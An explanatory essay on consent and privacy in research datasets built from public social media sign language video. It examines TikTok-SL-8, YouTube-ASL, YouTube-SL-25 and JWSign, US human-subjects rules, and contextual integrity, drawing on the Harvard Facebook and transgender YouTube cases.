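# Privacy and consent in research datasets built from public social media video

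## How a public video becomes research data

Machine-learning systems that recognise, describe or translate what people do on camera are trained on large collections of video. Filming such a collection is slow and expensive, so researchers often use footage that people have posted publicly on YouTube, TikTok and similar sites. They sort the videos with software, label them and share the collection with other research groups. The people in the videos are usually recognisable, and researchers have rarely asked their permission. Researchers, lawyers and the communities filmed disagree about when this practice is acceptable.

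*Scraping* means collecting material from a website automatically, usually without a specific agreement with the site or the people on screen. A *scraped dataset* contains material that people posted for other purposes. The builders of a *consented dataset* instead recruit people, tell them how the material will be used and get their agreement. Microsoft's *ASL Citizen* is a consented dataset. Members of the signing community recorded themselves performing single signs of American Sign Language to train software that looks up a sign in a dictionary from a video of it. Its builders point out that some scraped datasets include videos without explicit consent from the creator or the signer.

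Privacy is hardest to protect in sign language video, because the face and body that identify a person also carry the language. The field is also severely short of data. *The FATE Landscape of Sign Language AI Datasets* (Bragg, Caselli and colleagues, 2021), a survey of fairness and ethics by four deaf and five hearing researchers, estimates that a typical dataset for sign recognition has up to 100,000 signs, while one for speech has up to five million words. Public video can supply much more. How2Sign, which was filmed in a studio, has a little over 80 hours of American Sign Language, while YouTube-ASL, which was scraped from YouTube, has about 984 hours and more than 2,500 signers, according to *SignDATA* (Chen and Lin, 2026).

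### The parties

Bragg and colleagues describe the making of a sign language dataset as a chain. A contributor gives recordings to a collector, who shares them with data users, whose research or products reach consumers. Signing communities feel the effects throughout and may take part at any point. The contributor normally grants rights at the start of the chain by signing a consent form or video release, or by accepting a website's terms of use. Those conditions bind everyone who receives the recordings later. If the contributors agreed only to research, a company further down the chain cannot use their videos in a product.

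Scraping changes the start of the chain. The *uploader*, meaning the account holder who posts a video, takes the contributor's place without knowing it, and may not be the person on screen. A teacher can post a student's exercise, and a fan can post an interpreter at a concert. The *signer* is anyone using a sign language in the video, whether deaf or hearing, fluent or still learning. Other people may walk through the background, and a signer telling a story may mention relatives who never came near the camera. (Consented datasets have this last problem too. As Bragg and colleagues note, the main signer's consent does not cover the bystanders.)

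The platform sits between these people and the dataset builder. Its *platform terms*, the contract between the site and its users, usually restrict automated collection. Later users get the dataset from the builder, and they may work in another country and may never have heard of the people whose videos they download. They inherit very few of the promises that would come with a consented dataset, because a scraped dataset has no document recording what uses people agreed to, how long anyone may keep the footage or whom to write to about deleting it. The uploader accepted the platform terms in order to post videos, not to take part in research.

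### Why signing is a hard case

Signers use their faces as well as their hands for grammar, so hiding the face removes part of the sentence. In American Sign Language, raised eyebrows turn a statement into a yes-or-no question, and lowered eyebrows usually go with a question about who, what or why. A mouth shape can act as an adverb, so the same hand movement can mean doing something carelessly or doing it with ease. Gaze can show which person or place the signer is referring to.

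Blurring faces, the usual remedy, works badly for sign language video. A dataset of people cooking still shows cooking after every face is blurred, but Chen and Lin point out that a signer's face and body motion are themselves the message. This makes it inherently difficult to separate the content from biometric data (measurements of the body that can identify someone). Software can replace the picture with *pose landmarks*, the coordinates of points on the hands, body and face that a program estimates from each frame, though detailed facial landmarks may still identify the signer.

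Speech researchers can also protect privacy by keeping the transcript and discarding the recording. Sign languages have no equivalent of a transcript. Inventors have proposed several writing systems, such as SignWriting and si5s, but Bragg and colleagues report that none is widely used. Linguists' notations take training to use and handle some constructions poorly, particularly signs that depict a scene, where the handshape might represent a vehicle and the movement its path. An English caption can't replace the video either, because American Sign Language is a separate language with its own grammar. The caption is a translation, and the original exists only as video.

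The signing community is also small enough that a viewer may well be able to name the person in a clip without any software. Many signers know one another or have acquaintances in common, so an unnamed face gives them less cover than it would among millions of strangers. Bragg and colleagues give the example of a deaf person who may meet the same interpreter at a divorce hearing, a doctor's appointment, a job interview and then a party. Their survey also summarises earlier research on why people hesitate to contribute sign language recordings. People worried about being recognised and about misuse of the videos, but they also had more ordinary worries about showing their homes, looking presentable and signing well enough.

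### Building TikTok-SL-8

TikTok-SL-8, a dataset from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Saarbrücken, is small enough to show the whole process clearly. In *Seeing, Signing, and Saying*, Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025) set out to build sign language datasets from social media with as little human labour as possible. They used vision-language models, which produce text from video and a written instruction. The dataset is meant for training translation systems, so each useful item pairs a stretch of signing with words that mean the same thing.

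The team chose hashtags by reading TikTok video descriptions in English and the local language, then collected the videos posted under them. They also collected videos from users who regularly post good sign language content, whom they found by looking through profiles among TikTok's top recommendations. Of the 22 hashtags, seven are plainly about learning, including tags for classes, for students and for people who want to learn British or Australian signing. Teachers use such tags to find an audience, but learners use them too. Bragg and colleagues had already noticed that many students post homework or show off new skills on public platforms; a YouTube search for American Sign Language homework returned hundreds of student videos. Students who post homework for a teacher to mark probably don't expect it to be used in developing a translation system.

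A model called Qwen2.5-VL then checked whether each video showed one or more people with a clearly visible and recognisable face. If the face was hidden or could not identify anyone, the instruction required the answer "No" and the video was removed. The filter has a sound linguistic purpose, because facial expressions carry meaning in signing. But assuming it worked, it also limited the dataset to people whom a viewer could identify. A signer who had worn a mask or turned away from the camera would have been left out.

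The same model then received a second instruction, to judge whether the person in the video is primarily using German Sign Language, or whichever language the team was collecting, with the video's description and hashtags as evidence. The permitted final answers were "Deaf or Hearing", which describe hearing status rather than language use. Hearing interpreters sign for a living, many hearing children of deaf parents grow up signing, and plenty of deaf people do not sign. Bragg and colleagues suggest that most users of sign languages may not be deaf.

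Yazdani and colleagues probably wanted a quick way to separate committed signers from people trying out a few gestures. But this step uses a model to guess a fact about someone's body, and the guess may depend as much on the hashtags as on the signing. If the filter kept only the videos labelled "Deaf", which seems to be the design, then a person's inclusion in TikTok-SL-8 means that a model classified them as deaf. The researchers acknowledge that the models can make mistakes at this step, such as labelling hearing people as signers, but they did not measure how often the deaf-or-hearing label was right.

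The next step after filtering was labelling. TikTok videos seldom have proper captions, but creators often place text on the picture, so the model extracted that text and translated it where necessary. On-screen text is an unreliable guide to what someone is signing, since it may be the title of a lesson, an advertisement for an app or the name of a song. The team therefore instructed a different model, Phi-4-multimodal, to act as a professional interpreter and answer yes or no to whether the text matched the signing. They used a different model because models tend to favour their own output.

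The resulting dataset has 4,800 videos with a total length of 49 hours, or about 37 seconds per video. British Sign Language has the largest share, with 1,201 videos and 15 hours, and Chinese Sign Language the smallest, with 218 videos and two hours. The other six languages are American, Australian, French, German, Italian and Swedish Sign Language. The only manual steps were choosing the hashtags, picking the users and writing the instructions. None of the four instructions is to check whether the person on screen is a child, whether the scene is private or whether anyone else is in the shot. Automation also removes the chance that a person collecting the videos would notice such things without looking for them.

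To test the pipeline, the first author, a hearing annotator who is not a native signer, checked about 150 samples from the German and American portions. The annotator compared the signs with the captions and with viewers' comments under the videos, so the research used commenters' words as well. The pipeline's overall accuracy was 0.75 for German Sign Language and 0.82 for American Sign Language. Precision, the share of the pipeline's acceptances with which the annotator agreed, matters more for privacy, and it was 0.91 for American but only 0.72 for German. If the sample is representative, more than a quarter of the German videos that the pipeline accepted have text that does not match the signing. Those signers bear any loss of privacy, while their videos do little for translation and may do some harm.

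### Release and reuse

Yazdani and colleagues publish a list of TikTok's video identifiers and their pipeline code, and later users download the videos themselves. This is a *video-ID release*. Unlike posting the footage, it avoids redistributing other people's recordings. If an uploader deletes a video or makes it private, its identifier also stops working for later users, although copies already made are unaffected. A licence on the list does not cover the footage, which remains subject to whatever rights and terms already applied to it.

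Later users turn the list into training material. Chen and Lin's toolkit, SignDATA, handles other datasets, including YouTube-ASL, but the steps would be much the same for any list of videos. The software downloads the footage and captions and cuts them into segments. It finds the person in the frame, skips segments that don't show exactly one person, and then either crops the video to the signer or extracts pose landmarks. Finally, it packs the results into files that a training program can read quickly. Each sample's record includes the video identifier, which is good practice for reproducing experiments but also links the landmarks to the original post, even when no picture is attached.

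The last form of reuse is the trained model. The TikTok-SL-8 team trained two translation systems on the American and German portions of their dataset. On American Sign Language, the stronger one scored 5.59 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches a reference translation. That is a poor score, but the team offers the data as rough material for the early stage of training and the test as a baseline. They also printed the wording of four videos beside the machine translations, so that wording is now in the proceedings of Yazdani and colleagues' September 2025 conference in Varna, Bulgaria. Models themselves can memorise parts of their training data, which Bragg and colleagues single out as a concern for small communities.

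Because the code is public, other groups can use the method to collect videos beyond the original 4,800. The TikTok-SL-8 paper describes its instructions as easy to adapt to other sign languages and names Instagram and Pinterest among the platforms with signing to collect. Another group could change the hashtags and build a new dataset without much effort. This reuse is intended, and it could help with languages that have almost no training data. The questions about TikTok-SL-8 would also apply to these future datasets.

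### Names, faces and identifiers

Yazdani and colleagues do not disclose the usernames of the people they selected by hand, for privacy reasons. Whether this protects anyone depends on whether the data is pseudonymised or anonymised, a distinction that dataset papers often blur. *Pseudonymisation* removes or replaces names and account handles, but other information can still lead to the person. *Anonymisation* changes the data so that no one can reasonably identify the person. It is easy to describe video data as anonymised when it has only been pseudonymised.

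Georgia Tech's *Popsign Version 1.0*, a dataset of signing collected with participants' consent, is a useful comparison because it is open about the limits of its privacy protections. It identifies the main risk as someone linking a participant's face and body to their full name, and reduces that risk by replacing names with "anonymized user IDs". It acknowledges that people may still recognise participants by their faces alone, and that this risk is unavoidable with video data. By the definitions above, this is pseudonymisation rather than anonymisation. However, participants signed a consent form that told them identifiable photos and clips might appear in talks, papers and online databases.

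TikTok-SL-8 protects its subjects less than the Georgia Tech recordings do. A stranger has to recognise a participant's face to identify them in the Georgia Tech recordings. With a working TikTok identifier, the stranger can open the post and see the account that published it, often along with years of other videos. Withholding the usernames keeps a ready-made list of favoured signers out of the paper, and readers can't tell from the text which accounts the team sought out and which it found under a hashtag. But this gives the people in the videos little protection, because the dataset itself leads back to them.

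### What the example leaves open

The TikTok-SL-8 preprint has a limitations section on long videos, misclassification and the wording of the instructions, but it does not discuss consent or TikTok's terms. The team may still have considered both, since researchers sometimes settle such matters with an ethics board or legal department and leave them out of the paper. But a signer who came across the dataset could not learn from the preprint whether anyone had approved the collection, or on what grounds.

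The first question is whether anyone contacted the people in the videos, at least the hand-picked users, who would have been easy to reach. People disagree about how much it matters if nobody did. Some hold that posting publicly is permission enough. Others start from *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. By that standard, sharing a clip with fellow learners is different from using it as training data. Still others would require the signer's agreement beforehand, or want Deaf communities to have a say over the data as a whole.

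The remaining questions are more technical, and some may have firmer answers. If hiding usernames does little, could software disguise the signer and leave the language intact? Did TikTok's terms allow the collection, and does it matter that the team released identifiers instead of files? EU law gives stricter protection to *special-category data*, which includes health data and biometric data used to identify a person. Do a model's "Deaf or Hearing" guesses about strangers on TikTok fall under those rules, and does a recognisable face?

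## The view that posting publicly is permission enough

Few dataset builders argue at length that a public post is permission enough. They express the view in a sentence or two of their ethics statements, and more plainly by collecting public videos and reporting no attempt to ask the people in them. But their reasons together make a stronger case than those brief statements suggest.

The case for this view is that people who post a video publicly have chosen to let strangers watch it, since YouTube also lets them keep it private or leave it unlisted, so that only those with the link can find it. *YouTube-ASL* (Uthus, Tanzer and Georg, 2023) uses only listed public videos with manually uploaded captions, because automatic captions follow speech, not signing. The caption requirement also helps the ethical case, since a signer who takes the trouble to write English captions presumably wants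 to reach people who don't sign. The team released the dataset as video IDs, which left the footage under the uploader's control.

The shortage of sign language data adds to the case. Translation systems for spoken languages often learn from tens or hundreds of millions of sentence pairs, orders of magnitude more than sign language datasets offer, as Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues (2027) report in *Machine Translation for Sign Languages*. General-purpose AI models have not obviously filled the gap. In *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026), two such models from 2025 attempted the How2Sign test without special training. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.41 BLEU and GPT-5 scored 0.10. (Newer models may do better.)

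Deaf people stand to gain from better tools because interpreters are often unavailable, expensive or hard to schedule (Ni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Sign-Language Datasets at Scale*). About 80% of people with disabling hearing loss live in low- and middle-income countries, whose sign languages researchers have mostly ignored (Gueuwou, Siake and colleagues, 2023, *JWSign*). A defender of scraping can therefore argue that a strict consent rule also harms deaf people. A university might find the money to film a few dozen American signers, but hardly anyone will do the same for most of the world's 300 or so sign languages.

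### YouTube-ASL

Google's YouTube-ASL, published in 2023, became the standard source of American Sign Language for training translation systems. In January 2022 the team retrieved videos that YouTube's automatic tagging had linked to sign language. The tagging could not recognise signing itself, so it missed signers who never mentioned sign language in a title or description. The team removed videos that were very short or very long, had an unsuitable resolution or frame rate, or, according to person-detection software, never showed exactly one person on screen during a caption. This left 88,002 candidates.

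Three native signers hired by Google then chose which videos to keep. They rejected a video if it was in another sign language, or if the captions mistranslated the signing or were badly out of sync with it. They accepted signers of every skill level if an ASL user could understand them, and to save time they could give a whole channel one label. They kept 11,093 videos from 2,519 channels, with 984 hours of footage and 610,193 captions. None of the team's stated reasons for rejection concerns who is on screen or how old they are.

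To show how useful the data was, Uthus and colleagues trained a deliberately simple translator. Software reduced each frame to 85 pose landmarks, and a language model pretrained on English web text turned the sequence into a sentence. After training on YouTube-ASL and then on How2Sign, the system scored 12.39 BLEU on How2Sign, where the previous best was 8.03. Trained on YouTube-ASL alone, it scored 3.95. Given a sentence about distilling lavender oil, their best model produced one about feeding "a set of baiting lizards for a lava field oil", and the team wrote that the translations were "not yet useful in the real world".

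In their ethics statement, the team concedes that sign language data poses a privacy problem and that techniques for disguising signers were not mature enough to help. They justify going ahead on the grounds that uploaders had made the videos publicly visible and that a list of video identifiers automatically reflects later changes to the videos. They describe their pose landmarks as a form of anonymisation, but add that landmarks don't suit every method and may make translation worse. They also acknowledge that the signers may not be representative. They see "little risk of societal harm" until translation approaches usable quality, except that someone might rely on a bad translator by mistake.

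That last claim seems right about translators, but a collection of recognisable people can cause harm however badly the translator works. A list that leads to thousands of signers' videos is just as useful to someone who wants to find or imitate signers whether the best BLEU score is 12 or 40. On the privacy of the people shown, the statement relies only on public visibility and the release of identifiers.

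### Larger collections with less human checking

In *YouTube-SL-25*, Tanzer and Zhang (2024) extended the method to more than 25 sign languages. Their dataset contains 39,197 videos (3,207 hours) from 3,072 channels, including all of YouTube-ASL. They could not hire native signers for so many languages, so the first author, a hearing, non-native signer, sorted the candidates over a four-day weekend. He grouped 81,623 videos by channel and sampled a few from each. In languages he didn't know, he relied on clues such as whether the captions changed when the signer paused.

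This worked well for its purpose. In a later check of 100 randomly chosen videos, he found one that clearly did not belong and four doubtful ones, but the check covered signing and captions, not the circumstances of the people shown. The team also dropped the one-person filter and kept conversations, which are valuable for research but show more people for each person who uploaded a video. To measure how representative the dataset was, the team then used software to estimate the signers' skin tone and gender presentation. It warns against using the estimates except in aggregate. Still, like the hearing-status labels in TikTok-SL-8, these are guesses about people's bodies that nobody in the videos had asked for.

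Another Google project, *Scaling Sign Language Translation* (Zhang, Tanzer and Firat, 2024), used about 6,600 hours of captioned YouTube video and did no human filtering. Three native signers had spent several months on the first 984 hours and one researcher had spent four days on the next 2,200 or so, but nobody checked the rest by hand.

Other groups now treat these collections as ordinary research materials. For example, *Lost in Translation, Found in Embeddings* (2025) uses the American and British portions of YouTube-SL-25, about 1,468 hours of video from 2,583 channels.

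### How much scale improves translation

The argument from need depends on whether more public video produces better translation. The rise from 8.03 to 12.39 BLEU isn't enough to show that it does, because the two scores come from different systems. Google's model scored only 1.22 when trained on How2Sign alone, but the team had set it up for large datasets and had not tuned it for a small one, so comparing against that score may overstate how much the web video helped.

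Comparisons within one method are more informative. *Towards Privacy-Aware Sign Language Translation at Scale* (Rust, Shi and colleagues, 2024) trained a video model on either How2Sign or YouTube-ASL, with all faces blurred, and then taught both versions to translate using How2Sign. *MoGloss* (Hong and Košecká, 2026) trained a translator on different fractions of a 1,112-hour collection, about two thirds of it from YouTube. The two Google teams compared American signing alone with a mixture of sign languages, and scored the results with BLEURT, a trained model's estimate of how close a translation's meaning is to the reference.

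| Study | Smaller training set | Larger training set | Score on How2Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust and colleagues | How2Sign, about 80 hours | YouTube-ASL, 984 hours | 7.0 to 11.7 BLEU |
| Hong and Košecká | A quarter of the translated sentences | All of them | 5.8 to 10.4 BLEU |
| Tanzer and Zhang | American only, 1,394 hours | All languages, 3,207 hours | 46.6 to 47.9 BLEURT |
| Zhang and colleagues, ByT5 Base model | American only, about 2,800 hours | All languages, about 6,600 hours | 30.4 to 37.1 BLEURT |

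All four scores rise, but some of the gains are less certain than they look. Hong and Košecká gave the smaller training sets fewer training steps, which may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues tested nine models, and on How2Sign the extra data improved five and made four worse. With American video alone, their best score was 34.9, from a different model, so the best result improved by only about two points.

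The gains for less-resourced languages are larger. When Tanzer and Zhang added the other languages to the American video, their score for Swiss German Sign Language rose from 27.9 to 37.7 BLEURT, far above the 23.6 of the best entry in a 2023 competition. This is probably the best evidence that scraping can help signers who are poorly served by studio projects. The translations were still poor. "She is allergic to bee stings," signed in Swiss Italian Sign Language, came out as "She has a better bee." The YouTube footage also underrepresents many signers, since 43% of it is American and none of the 55 sign languages in the team's table is African.

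SHuBERT, a 2025 system that learned from YouTube-ASL, scored 16.2 BLEU on How2Sign, nearly four points above Google's result with the same web video, so better methods must explain most of that gain. In *VTaMo*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) reached 18.47 with How2Sign's own training set as the only signing data. They trained their model to match stretches of video explicitly to words. It beat SHuBERT and the other large-scale systems in their comparison, which leaves out Google's 6,600-hour project. *SignFLIP* (2026) gives a score of 15.1 for a system that uses only pose data.

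VTaMo's result is good evidence that a team can do well on How2Sign without scraping more video, but weaker evidence that a useful translator could be built without it. How2Sign has only 11 signers, and, as Uthus and colleagues noted, most of them appear in both the training and test portions, along with some of the same scripts. A system can therefore benefit from learning how those few people sign. Hu and colleagues replaced the signers' appearance with synthetic bodies and lost only 0.33 points, but the synthetic signers kept the original movements. Public video has thousands of people signing at home, in classrooms and outdoors, and a benchmark of 11 people in a studio can't measure how much that variety helps.

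The published scores also warrant caution. When Hong and Košecká retrained earlier methods on the same YouTube-ASL material, the original Google system scored 3.32 on How2Sign instead of 12.39, and none of their three versions of SHuBERT reached 1.5. SHuBERT's developers had not released their translation code, which made it difficult to copy faithfully. Hong and Košecká also found that YouTube-ASL contains the videos behind 608 of the 908 test sentences in OpenASL, another popular benchmark. Their own model scored 31.66 on those sentences and 18.92 on the rest. Some of the apparent benefit of scale on OpenASL probably comes from training on the test videos.

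Judging by these numbers, a large increase in web video probably adds around four or five BLEU points on How2Sign when the method stays the same, and better methods have probably added a similar amount. But the experiments measure the value of having more signing, not of collecting it without asking. YouTube-SL-25 has 209 hours of Indian Sign Language from eight channels and 25 hours of Pakistani Sign Language from one. Writing to nine account holders would have been possible, even if some had refused or never answered.

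### JWSign's two reasons

JWSign is unusual because its builders say that they did not ask the people shown, and explain why. The dataset covers 2,530 hours of Bible translations in 98 sign languages from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. Gueuwou and colleagues estimate that about 1,500 people appear in it, and argue that the research "poses no risk to their privacy" because the team distributes no videos and trains only models that translate signing into text.

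The first reason accurately describes what the team published. JWSign consists of links and a program that loads the data automatically, but the program is meant to make the videos easy for other researchers to use. A list of links can provide nearly everything that a folder of files would. Hong and Košecká downloaded 10,709 of YouTube-ASL's 11,093 videos three years after its release. Publishing links therefore does little to limit who obtains the footage or what they do with it.

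To count the signers, the researchers used face-recognition software to turn the face in each clip into 128 numbers, then grouped the clips whose numbers were similar. They counted 1,460 people, probably an undercount because the method worked less well for Black and Asian signers. The researchers had no interest in naming anyone, but another recipient of the links could run the same software and compare the results with photographs from elsewhere to try to identify the signers.

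The second reason is stronger, at least for the models in the paper. A system that outputs text cannot display a signer's face, and the team did not share its trained models. The text is also harmless here because it consists of Bible verses. The argument would be weaker for ordinary YouTube videos, whose captions contain personal details. In one caption that Hong and Košecká print as an example, someone gives their first and last name. A translation model could memorise and repeat a sentence like that.

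The larger problem is that the second reason describes one team's decision, and later users can decide differently. Gueuwou and colleagues call generating signing an important research problem, though they did not work on it. Translation and generation are also becoming less separate, as the model in *SignFLIP* does both. Uthus and colleagues expect the mix of skill levels and dialects in YouTube-ASL to make it less useful for generation, but this reassurance applies less to JWSign, which has studio recordings of careful translations. JWSign's loader displays the website's licensing terms, which allow personal and noncommercial use, but the notice cannot prevent anyone from training a model that generates signing.

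A better defence of JWSign would be that the signers worked in a studio on translations for a religious publisher and very likely knew that the public would see the videos. That is quite different from a student's homework on TikTok. But the publisher posted the videos, not the signers. The researchers wrote to its legal offices in the United States and Switzerland to request permission, had received no reply when they published, and promised to comply with a refusal. They evidently thought the publisher's permission worth seeking, but they did not seek permission from the 1,500 people on screen.

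### The US rule on human subjects

Researchers in the United States can often scrape public video without ethics board review. The main regulation, the Common Rule (the core provisions of 45 CFR Part 46), applies to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund, though some universities extend it to all their research. It generally doesn't cover research that a company funds itself.

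The current definitions date from a revision that took effect in 2018. Under section 46.102, a *human subject* is a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information through intervention or interaction and then uses it, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates "identifiable private information". Downloading a video involves no interaction with the signer, so whether the signer counts as a human subject usually depends on the second part of the definition.

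*Private information* includes behaviour in a setting where a person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording. It also includes information, such as a medical record, that someone provided for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect will not become public. Information is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out whose it is. A signer who posts a video of herself on a public channel expects an audience, so a board would normally conclude that the video isn't private. The project then has no human subjects in the legal sense, and the board has nothing to review. This holds even though her face is recognisable, because the information has to be both private and identifiable.

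A pupil in a teacher's video is a harder case, because the pupil may have signed for the class and reasonably expected the recording to stay there. The definition of private information depends on the expectations of the person it concerns, so the video may well contain private information even though the teacher made it public. But section 46.104(d)(4)(i) exempts secondary research, meaning research that reuses material from some other activity, when the identifiable private information is "publicly available". The exemption does not depend on what the pupil expected, who published the video or whether the pupil agreed, and it also covers information about children.

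Someone still has to decide that a project is exempt. The rule doesn't specify who, and federal guidance recommends that researchers not decide for themselves. At many universities, a member of the board's staff checks a short application, which is much less than a full review. Even in a full review, under the rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the findings among the risks of the research. A board would therefore have little scope to consider whether a cheap translator might one day replace interpreters.

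The 2018 revision added the word "generates" to the definition, and scraped datasets increasingly contain information that software has generated about people, such as a guess that someone in a video is deaf. Even if the video is public, the guess reveals something the person never posted. It is unclear whether a board would treat that guess as private information.

The Common Rule supports this view, since American regulators have decided that public material usually doesn't need the protection they give to medical records or interviews. But an exemption means only that a project doesn't need review and consent under that rule, and a researcher can comply with the rule fully and still treat someone unfairly.

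### People who did not choose to post

The main objection is that an uploader who chooses to post a video publicly cannot give permission for everyone else in it. Besides pupils and interpreters, this affects children filmed by their parents and people who agreed to be interviewed only for the news.

These cases are not rare. Uthus and colleagues used the number of channels as a minimum estimate of the number of signers. They show how low such an estimate can be with OpenASL, which draws on only three YouTube channels but has about 220 signers by its builders' count. Two of those channels, both news programmes, are also the largest in YouTube-ASL. Most of the other channels in YouTube-ASL are much smaller, and many probably show one person talking to a camera. But nobody has published a count of how many people in YouTube-ASL or YouTube-SL-25 uploaded their own videos.

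The best reply is that publishing the videos exposed these people before any researcher collected the footage. If a teacher posted a video of a pupil without permission, the teacher wronged the pupil, and the remedy is for the teacher to take it down. Historians who study old television interviews don't ask every interviewee for permission, and few people think they should. A defender can add that dataset builders can avoid the worst cases by keeping only channels where one adult addresses the camera and leaving out classrooms and children.

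This view works fairly well for the interviewee, who knew that a programme would broadcast the conversation and could have declined, and for an interpreter at a televised press conference. It works badly for the pupil and the child, who may have had no say in the original post. They may not even know that it exists, in which case they can't ask the teacher or parent to remove it. The dataset's builder had a chance to notice the teacher's mistake but did not look for it, and the dataset can spread that mistake to research groups the teacher has never heard of.

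The suggestion about filtering is more promising, because it would bring the practice closer to the principle that is supposed to justify it. Filtering would exclude some footage, particularly the conversations that Tanzer and Zhang were right to regard as valuable. It would also require someone to watch the videos and consider the people in them. That is possible on a smaller scale: *The TUB Sign Language Corpus Collection* (2025) uses hand-picked YouTube videos and includes licence information, which YouTube-SL-25 does not provide. Because a licence still comes from the uploader, the collection would also need to record whether the uploader and the signer in each video are the same person.

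## The view that a public post keeps the limits its maker expected

Even if the person on screen uploaded the video herself to a public account, knowing that strangers might watch it, defenders of contextual integrity would not treat the upload as permission for every use. They argue that she shared the video with an audience and a purpose in mind, and that a "public" setting does not cancel those limits. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum used the same reasoning to argue that surveillance can violate people's privacy even in public.

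### The five parts of an information flow

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its *context*, a part of social life such as health care, education or friendship. Tenants tell building owners about their finances without giving up any privacy, because both sides expect this sharing. A priest who repeats a confession to even one person breaks a norm.

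A full description of an information flow includes the subject, sender, recipient, type of information and *transmission principle*, the condition under which the information passes. Consent is one such condition. Others are that the recipient keeps the information secret, pays for it, or reveals something in return. Nissenbaum reports that in two large studies using hypothetical scenarios, people considered all five parts when they judged a practice.

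A student in a beginners' class might post a video of herself practising British signs under a hashtag for learners. The search for TikTok-SL-8 videos included several such hashtags.

| | On TikTok | In a training set |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A learner showing what she can do so far | An example of someone using British Sign Language |
| Sender | The learner | The dataset builder, then anyone who passes on a copy |
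| Recipient | Followers, other learners and strangers who come across the video | Research groups and perhaps companies |
| Type of information | Practice signing, perhaps with a joke about her mistakes | Signing paired with text, pose landmarks and a guess about her hearing |
| Transmission principle | She can read the comments, reply and delete the video | The builder does not tell her, and existing copies survive deletion |

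The footage is the same in both columns, but its whole context has changed. The last row is the easiest to overlook. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about street cameras, noting that people in a street can see who is looking at them but not who watches the recording. The learner's followers have accounts and leave comments, while a research group may download her video without leaving a trace she would notice.

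A learner's acceptance of TikTok's terms when she joined does little to justify using her videos in research. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that such agreements depend on the assumption that people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. A learner who joined in 2020 could not have known what a university in another country would do with her videos five years later.

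The type of information also changes when software infers something new. Nissenbaum discusses the American retailer Target, which analysed purchases to work out which customers were pregnant. Customers may have accepted that Target knew what they bought without accepting this inference. She suggests that, if anything, the stricter norms about pregnancy should also apply to the shopping data that reveals it. The "Deaf or Hearing" label in TikTok-SL-8 is the same kind of inference, except for creators who already say they are deaf.

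Under this theory, a practice that breaks a norm can still be acceptable. Nissenbaum presumes that established norms are right, then compares them with the new practice in terms of the interests of everyone affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. Medical confidentiality, for instance, spares patients embarrassment but also protects health, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which can harm other people's health as well as their own. The same test can go against the individual, as when public health officials need to know about a contagious disease.

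Contextual integrity could justify or rule out using the learner's video. A translator trained partly on it might help many deaf people. But people use learners' hashtags to practise in front of one another, and some might stop if they knew that strangers were collecting their mistakes. Beginners' signing is also poor material for training a translator, so a builder would lose little by leaving it out. Using a fluent signer's news bulletin for the general public would be much easier to justify, possibly even without asking the signer. Contextual integrity therefore doesn't always require researchers to get consent.

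### Facebook profiles from one university class

A Facebook study was an early test of the argument that data was already public. In March 2006, sociologists from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, began downloading the profiles of an entire first-year university class for a project called "Tastes, Ties, and Time", which Zimmer (2010) examines in *But the data is already public*. The researchers had permission from Facebook and the university, but not from the students. They recorded the students' ethnicity, home state, politics, sexual interests, friends and cultural tastes, added housing records from the university, and planned to repeat the download every year until the class graduated.

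When the team released the first year's data in September 2008, it described the source only as a university in the northeastern United States. The team relied on five protections. Research assistants saved only what they could see by default from their own Facebook accounts. The team also removed the students' names, withheld the labels for their cultural tastes until 2011, made recipients promise not to identify anyone, and got approval from Harvard's ethics board.

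Within days, Zimmer worked out that the university was almost certainly Harvard, without opening the dataset. The public description of the data and the researchers' remarks pointed to a private New England college with 1,640 students in the class, which left seven candidates. Only Harvard offered the exact list of majors. He did not try to identify any students, but the class had only one student each from Montana, Delaware and three other states. Anyone who knew the identity of one of these students could have looked up that student's politics. The team stopped approving requests for the data in October 2008, and the dataset was still offline when Zimmer's article appeared in 2010.

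The project's leader, Jason Kaufman, said that the team had used only what was available on Facebook. Zimmer points out that what was available depended on who was looking. Facebook let students show their profiles only to people at their own university, and the assistants belonged to that network. They could save a page that people outside the university couldn't see, and the team could then release its contents. Zimmer infers this from how the settings worked and doesn't know how many students it affected. But the assistants found 152 profiles they could not open, so at least some students were using the settings to limit who saw them.

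Kaufman also compared the research to sitting in a public square and taking notes on the people there, which nobody thinks requires consent. Zimmer replied that an observer in a square sees whoever happens to pass, misses most of what goes on and has to guess people's age or ethnicity. The Facebook team started from a list of names, covered nearly a whole class over several years, and recorded facts that no observer in a square could have seen. This reply is somewhat weaker against the builder of a TikTok dataset, who has no list of names and collects only what any visitor to the site can watch.

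### Videos of gender transition

In another case, anyone could watch the videos on YouTube. Karl Ricanek, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, wanted face-recognition software to keep track of people whose faces change during hormone therapy. His team collected videos in which 38 transgender people documented their transitions. In *Feeling fixes* (2022), an audit of the project, Keyes and Austin put the dataset at more than a million frames. The project's webpage gave an average of 278 images per person, or about 10,600 in all, perhaps because it counted only selected images.

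One woman in the dataset spoke to The Verge for *Transgender YouTubers had their videos grabbed to train facial recognition software* (2017). Other people's videos had helped her, and she had posted her own to "pay it forward" to other transgender people. Her videos then became material for a technology that could expose the people she wanted to help. She had not hidden her identity, but the collection still felt to her like a violation of privacy. She also pointed out that many transgender people are afraid of anything that helps others pick them out.

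Ricanek told The Verge that the dataset was only a set of links, that he had never shared it for commercial purposes and that he had stopped giving access to it about three years earlier. His team had tried to contact the people in the videos "as a courtesy", but might have included those who didn't answer. He apologised for any pain he had caused and said he had been investigating whether a terrorist could use hormones to get past face recognition at a border.

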